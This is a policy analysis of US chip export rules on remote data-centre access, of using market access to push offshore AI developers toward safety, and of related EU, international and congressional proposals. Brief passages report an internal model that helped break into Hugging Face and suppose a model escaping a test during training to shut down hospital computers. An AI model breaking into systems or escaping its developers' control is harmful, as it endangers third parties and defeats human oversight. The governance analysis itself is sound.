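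*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, mainly requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to certain data centres abroad. It covers data centres in any foreign country that supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed.

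A volume of chips is significant if its combined "total processing performance" is above 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 36,000, so the threshold is about 330 of these chips. For the previous generation, the threshold is about 760 chips, based on Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates a score of 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

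To see what this means for training, suppose that a B200 achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical 16-bit speed, or 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

| Chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 330 (the threshold) | About a year | More than 10 years |
| 15,000 (Tencent's deal near Osaka) | About 9 days | About 3 months |

Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to train a small model or adapt an existing one, but not enough to train a leading one in a reasonable time. It might try to rent 300 chips at each of 50 sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. These sites, kept separate, would probably stay under the threshold, and the company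 could use them to serve customers, but linking them for one big training run would put them over it.

### A rule about chips rather than services

The rule's text attaches the licence to the chips, though news reports often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to ByteDance, the rule requires a licence for that change of use, even though the chips have not moved.

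This wording probably has a legal purpose. Congress gave BIS power over the movement of goods, and Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether the bureau could regulate cloud computing at all. The House had passed a bill to give it that power, but the Senate had not. If a court decides that renting out a chip is not a transfer of the chip, BIS may need that bill.

The claim is weakest for data centres that already had their chips and their Chinese customers before the rule appeared. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions". The main threat to them is being unable to buy the next generation of chips.

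Like a foreign bank under FATCA, the data centre has to identify its customers and act against some of them to keep its access to something American. Most banks had few American customers to lose, but ByteDance once brought in 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue, according to *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nscale also plans to list its shares in the United States at a valuation of $35 billion, which gives it another reason to obey American rules. But China could use its blocking rules to punish a data centre that does business there for dropping a Chinese customer.

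### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up somewhere else.

Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Microsoft could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the exemption depends on monthly reports to the government. The American government has less need to check each shipment in advance because it can reach Microsoft's managers and money directly. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, but it does not let them serve Chinese companies above the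 threshold.

BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible penalties it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List. The United States has no police in Thailand, so it wants the Thai government to check for evasion.

Companies reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. It also reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's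 *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This suggests that many companies take the rule seriously, but a delayed contract may still go ahead if BIS grants the licence.

### Would it help to move the headquarters?

A Chinese developer cannot avoid the licence requirement by moving the computers to another foreign country. ByteDance deals with Nscale through a unit in Singapore, and the chips are in Norway and Iceland, but Nscale still needs a licence because ByteDance's headquarters are in Beijing. Moving the computers to the United States might avoid the requirement, however. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad, since nobody has exported the chips.

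In theory, a company could avoid the controls by moving its headquarters. A company run from Singapore with no Chinese parent is not a restricted customer, even if its founders are Chinese. A new address would probably not be enough if the managers stayed in Beijing. The company would also need China's cooperation, which the Manus case suggests it might not get.

Manus would be a hard customer to classify. Its headquarters are in Singapore, but Tencent became its leading backer when investors bought the company back from Meta. If Tencent holds only a minority stake, it is not Manus's parent, but BIS still expects data centres to investigate any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries. A cautious data centre may turn Manus away, as some banks turned away Americans after FATCA.

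### Smuggled and licensed chips

The rule is less useful if Chinese developers can get the same chips in China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be some 750,000 chips.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The gap alone isn't suspicious, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for those.

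The price shows that many of these were AI servers, but some may have been legal. The average price rose sharply in 2026, when the United States began to consider licences for some AI chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip. SemiAnalysis also relies on private sources, which outsiders cannot check. Large-scale smuggling seems likely, but the amount is much less certain.

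The licensed sales could be just as large. The January rule caps China's purchases of each chip at half the number American customers have bought. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assumes that Nvidia has sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to Americans, which would let China buy up to 850,000. That is more than a thousand times the number a Chinese company can rent in one foreign data centre without a licence. BIS could refuse to license the sales, and China might not want the chips, but the two limits do not look like a consistent policy.

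### Chinese chips and better algorithms

Chinese developers can also use Chinese chips, but there are not yet enough of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. For now, losing access to foreign data centres hurts Chinese developers, but over several years the rule could reduce that harm by giving Huawei more customers.

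Better algorithms are harder to control, because they let a developer get the same result with fewer chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which was less than outsiders had usually guessed, and some of these models were the most capable in the world at the time.

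*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes a year to train on 330 chips today would take two months with next year's methods and about ten days with methods from the year after. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year, and BIS would have to keep lowering it to prevent that.

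The chips still matter, because a company with 15,000 of them can use the same methods and do 45 times as much as a company with 330. Developers also need computing power to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The controls are more likely to keep Chinese developers behind than to stop them from reaching any particular level of capability.

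### No safety conditions

BIS wants to stop China and the other listed countries from using AI for weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The rule controls who may train models but sets no safety conditions, such as requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft or be able to stop them from escaping.

Suppose Pellan has no Chinese parent and rents 5,000 B200s in Japan. It can train a dangerous model without testing it, and the data centre needs no licence to serve Pellan. If a company in Shanghai owned Pellan, the data centre would need a licence, however careful Pellan was.

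The rule also removes an earlier control on model weights, the numbers that training produces. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled exports. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and BIS has now formally withdrawn it.

BIS could attach safety conditions to the licences it grants, much as its January rule requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their remote users. But an American developer does not need a licence to train in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, so those conditions would not apply to it.

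## How well would market access work against a developer that trains offshore?

The American chip rule sets no safety conditions, but a state can set them for its own market. It can bar developers from selling there unless they tested and secured their models during training, or it can exclude any developer that carries out a forbidden training run. A developer that depends on those sales will probably pay for the tests. The threat is much weaker against one that gives its models away, uses them only in-house or has government backing.

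### A ban that costs €10 billion

Suppose Pellan, the invented developer in Singapore, plans a training run worth €10 billion to it, mainly because the new model would speed up its own research. The EU considers the run too dangerous and threatens to exclude Pellan from its market if it goes ahead. Pellan expects only €3 billion in profit from Europe, so it would rather lose that market than cancel the run. In the earlier model, the cost of complying (C) is larger than the value of the market (V).

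The EU then persuades the United States and several other countries to make the same threat. Together their markets are worth €12 billion to Pellan, which would now rather cancel the run than leave them all. But Pellan could also train the model secretly and keep selling its other products. If the states found out and punished it, Pellan would lose the €12 billion and the €0.1 billion of property they can seize. Cancelling is the better choice only if the chance of punishment is above about 83 per cent (10 divided by 12.1). For a rule that requires €0.4 billion of safety tests, a 13 per cent chance of punishment would be enough to make complying the better choice, even with Europe acting alone.

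The group of countries also has to stay together. Suppose it consists of four markets worth €3 billion each. If one of them keeps buying from Pellan, the other three can take away only €9.1 billion, which is too little to deter it even if punishment is certain. Each government has some reason to keep buying, since its citizens would still get Pellan's products.

### Four versions of Pellan

How much Pellan has to lose depends on how it makes its money:

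| Pellan's business | What it would lose | Who could detect a breach | Main lever left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access in the EU and the United States | Most of its revenue | Regulators, staff, the data centre | Exclusion and fines |
| Gives away model weights | Little revenue | Anyone, once the model is out | Hosting platforms, business users, chips |
| Keeps its strongest model in-house | Sales of its weaker models | Staff, the data centre, victims of an accident | Its other products, chips, its managers |
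| Has a state that wants it to defy foreign rules | Whatever the state does not replace | Foreign intelligence agencies, chip suppliers | Chips and negotiation between governments |

The seller is the easiest to influence because it needs customers, and the European Commission can test the models it offers and restrict their sale. But tests of a finished model show what it can do, and give much less evidence of how many chips Pellan used or whether the model nearly escaped during training. To learn that, the Commission would need accurate records, an employee willing to talk, or help from Singapore.

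Pellan could also keep the forbidden model out of Europe and go on selling an older one there. A penalty that covers only the forbidden model would then cost it very little. To put the full €3 billion at risk, the EU would have to exclude all of Pellan's products, including those that break no rule.

If Pellan publishes its weights for free, a ban on selling in Europe hardly affects its income. Developers that do this now matter a great deal. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a challenge to the best frontier model. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that restraint by companies with private weights lasts only until open models catch up, and that users can then run those models without guardrails.

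Regulators can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but they can put pressure on businesses that distribute or use the model. CEPS notes that GitHub and Hugging Face, the main platforms for distributing open models, depend on American infrastructure, so the United States could probably order them to remove a model. The EU can also stop European companies from building it into their products. These measures could keep the model out of a German hospital's software, but a criminal gang would find a copy elsewhere.

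The in-house case used to be a side issue because developers expected to sell almost everything they built. But several models in the news in 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. A developer can also benefit from a model without selling it to anyone. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By that estimate, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research.

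A developer that never planned to sell a model loses nothing when a market excludes it. The threat has to cover the developer's other products, and it becomes less effective as in-house use of the model becomes more valuable. Regulators may also not know that the model exists. The public learned from OpenAI that one of its internal models had helped break into Hugging Face. A more secretive company could have left the victim to work out where the attack came from.

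A hostile government can directly change a developer's financial incentives. Suppose the €12 billion group is united and certain to punish Pellan. Defiance would cost Pellan €12.1 billion, so it would cancel the run. If its government promised to replace €3 billion of that loss, defiance would cost only €9.1 billion and Pellan would go ahead. The government could achieve the same result by fining Pellan €3 billion for complying, and China's blocking rules already provide for penalties of this kind.

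Such a government can also keep inspectors out and forbid staff to answer questions from abroad. Control over the chip supply is then the best remaining lever, but it works only while the state can't make enough chips of its own. Other governments could threaten Pellan's business partners, as the United States threatened banks that handled Russian payments, but the Halkbank case suggests that a determined state can negotiate an end to such pressure.

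### Punishment after the fact

A market exclusion usually takes effect when a developer tries to sell its model, which can be many months after the dangerous training run. In the earlier timeline, Pellan starts training in January but doesn't launch in Europe until October. The threat of exclusion can prevent the training run only if Pellan believes it in January. Pellan could delete the model in October, but its engineers would still know how to build another.

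Delay weakens the threat further. Suppose the €12 billion would come in at €2 billion a year for six years. If the governments take two years to find the breach and act, Pellan has already earned €4 billion and loses only €8.1 billion. It would defy the ban even if it knew it would be punished. The governments would have to act within about a year of the breach to deter it, but PokerStars kept its American players for four and a half years after Congress passed the gambling act.

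Governments may also back down from excluding the model once it exists, because it may help doctors and programmers, and excluding it would deny those benefits to their own voters. Pellan can foresee this in January, which lowers its estimate of the chance of punishment.

A state could reduce both problems by making exclusion the default, much as FATCA made its 30 per cent tax the default. Pellan would have to prove how it trained a model before selling it. Officials would no longer have to discover a breach and then be willing to act on it. Pellan could still falsify its records, so the rule would work best if the data centre's operator had to confirm them.

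Market access does not help if the harm happens during training or in-house use. If Pellan's model breaks out of a test in May and shuts down a hospital's computers, losing the European market in October comes too late to help the patients. Someone has to be able to stop the run while it is under way, and in Singapore only the authorities, Pellan and the data centre's operator can do that.

### What companies have withheld from Europe

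European rules have already led developers to delay or withhold products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for Britain. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 per cent in the EU.

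GovAI used public sources to identify the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets. It tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially the rules on training with personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, writes that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", a stronger claim than the figures support. About 89 per cent of the models reached the EU without delay, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies withheld none of the models they released to the public.

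The delays have seldom kept Europeans from the best model available. The longest such gap lasted 71 days, when Europeans could not use the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, though European developers could already build on it. The most serious interruption was the US government's brief ban on foreign use of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

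Companies' explanations for delaying a launch call for some caution, because a delay is also a way to lobby. CEPA reports that many European policymakers think American companies have slowed launches on purpose to undermine the rules. The latest dispute is over Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, which Apple said in June 2026 it would not offer on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date for a later launch.

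Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which it said would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' data. It had proposed phasing in a solution over 18 months. The Commission saw this as a request for an exemption and refused it, according to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). A spokesman said nothing in the law prevented the launch.

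Apple's response shows a problem with regulating training through market access. Apple withheld one product but kept selling iPhones in Europe, so it gave up only a small part of its European business. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta did something similar when it released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe. European law affected who could use the models, but Meta had already trained them.

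We can learn little about the AI Act from the GovAI figures, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable. The figures also come from four large American companies, whereas an offshore developer with a few European customers might well decide to skip Europe altogether.

### Are large markets enough?

Gmeiner's master's thesis, *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), makes the optimistic argument that the Brussels effect should work on the big American developers, because they cannot afford to give up the EU market and one compliant model is considerably cheaper than two. The argument seems most plausible for rules about training, since a second training run for Europe could cost hundreds of millions of euros, while a second privacy policy costs almost nothing.

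Developers' need for funding is another reason to expect market access to work. A developer needs billions of dollars for each new generation of chips, and that money comes from customers or from investors who expect it to have customers. A company that cannot sell in Europe or the United States will find it hard to keep up with rivals that can. V therefore understates how much exclusion would hurt a developer that wants to stay at the frontier.

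Market access stops working as a lever when a rule costs a developer more than the markets are worth, and a ban on the most valuable training runs could easily cost that much. Several markets would have to act together, and they are not close to a common rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that most of the twenty jurisdictions cover the same subjects in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Seventeen define the models they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold. The others would need a new kind of law before they could ban training runs above a certain size.

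American participation would matter most, but it faces a constitutional obstacle. Gmeiner argues that if Congress enacted key duties from the AI Act, they would raise serious free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The obstacle is bigger for rules about what a chatbot may say than for rules about securing a data centre.

Countries with smaller markets have to worry that developers will leave them out. *Against Extraterritorial Reach* (Shemtov, 2026) opposes applying British copyright rules to models trained abroad, partly because this could discourage investment and limit Britain's access to advanced AI. GovAI found that Britain had fewer delays than the EU, despite broadly similar data protection laws, and attributed this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. British ministers may not want to give up that advantage.

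Europe and the United States can probably use market access to make commercial developers test and secure their models, wherever they train them. Enforcing a ban on training requires something stronger, because developers would lose much more by complying and a secret training run is hard to detect from outside.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes tying market access to the laws of the country where a developer works. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. Countries that passed would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from countries that failed. They could also stop selling chips to those countries.

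Aviation already uses market access to enforce international standards. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets safety standards and audits governments, but it cannot ground planes. The American aviation authority can bar the airlines of a country that does not meet the standards. Shipping is similar, since ports can refuse or detain ships from countries that fall short.

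In Pellan's case, Singapore would need a certificate. To get one, it would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the data centres they use, and bar data centres from serving unlicensed developers. Singapore's officials can enter Pellan's data centre and stop a run in progress, which European inspectors cannot do. The scheme deals with the timing problem by using a foreign government's power over its own territory, much as FATCA came to rely on foreign tax authorities.

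Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept importing from an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own certificate. This removes much of the temptation to leave enforcement to others, which broke up the group of four markets in the example. But they admit that if a few key markets left, others could leave in turn, and an agreement this strict would be harder to start.

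The scheme disadvantages honest developers in countries with weak governments, because they can't obtain a certificate themselves. Trager and colleagues would let the new organisation inspect companies directly when a government asks for help, which would make certification cheaper for poor countries. Such inspections wouldn't help a developer whose government refuses to take part.

The thresholds would also need constant revision. The proposal gives a training run of 10²⁴ operations as an example of one that should need a licence. On the earlier assumptions, about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips could perform that many operations in six weeks, so the licensing authority would soon have many applicants.

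### Lessons from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual model for trade measures of this kind. It required members to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and to restrict imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. Non-members were exempt if they could show that they followed the rules. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade measures probably helped, but so did money for poor countries and the arrival of affordable substitutes, which don't exist for frontier models.

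The treaty also called for its members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 the members decided that this was not feasible. The same problem would be worse with AI. A customs officer or an app store can block a chatbot from an uncertified country, but nobody can tell by looking at a drug or a car whether its maker used a forbidden model to design it. Trager and colleagues' restriction on supply chains would formally cover such goods, but enforcing it would depend on manufacturers' records, and a developer that used its best model only in-house could still sell products made with the model's help.

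### Bills in Congress

The closest American counterpart to the ozone treaty is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a list of protections. It would also forbid exporting chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The export ban would cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would apply to many chips that had already left the United States.

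The list is very long for an export condition. It includes safety reviews before a product's release, sharing AI wealth with the public, union jobs at data centres and a local right to reject data centres. Probably no country meets all of these conditions, so at first the bill would stop these exports. The bill also has no import ban, so a developer using Chinese chips could train as it liked and still sell to Americans, at least until Congress passed the review law.

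Other bills use different jurisdictional connections. Senator Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill (2025) would forbid Americans to advance AI in China, and includes bans on AI imports and exports. It relies mainly on nationality and origin, so a Chinese developer could not regain access by behaving more safely. A proposal from Senator Blackburn's office would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system until its developer had taken part in a federal evaluation programme. Because that rule concerns deployment, it would most naturally cover a foreign model when someone offers it in the United States.

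The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would prohibit systems that exceed human abilities or could disempower humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

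According to Reason, under the bill no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with certain "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research, even internally. The bill would therefore cover the in-house models that market access doesn't reach, as long as they are in the United States. "No person" would probably not cover Pellan's work in Singapore, because American courts presume that general wording applies only within the United States. The ban on funding might still hurt Pellan by cutting it off from investors in New York.

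*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to address development abroad. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the bill, objects that a ban in the United States would give China an advantage without removing the danger. Export controls answer part of this objection while China is short of chips. To answer the rest, the sponsors would need an agreement that includes China, because a Chinese developer with its government's support could survive without the American market.
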